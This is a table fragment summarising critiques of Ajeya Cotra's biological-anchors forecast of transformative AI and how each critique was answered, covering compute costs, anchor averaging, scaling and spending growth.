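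| Computer prices will fall more slowly | Barnett | Cotra thought her rate had roughly held, and raised the starting point | Answered |
| The anchors contradict one another, so averaging them is wrong | Roodman | Cotra kept the average; forum readers defended it | Answered |
| Biology cannot show when AI will arrive | Yudkowsky | Cotra and Karnofsky replied; Cotra kept using brain size | Answered |
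| Current architectures may never be enough | Lin | Kokotajlo disagreed; Cotra became more confident in scaling | Answered |
| The evolution anchor leaves out the environment | Sempere | Readers cited Cotra's original reasons for leaving it out | Answered |
| A brain-like algorithm could make TAI much cheaper | Byrnes | A reader questioned his assumptions | Ignored by Cotra |
| Spending will grow much more slowly | Superforecasters | Open Philanthropy gave the tournament report a prize; Hadshar and others disputed the forecast | Answered |
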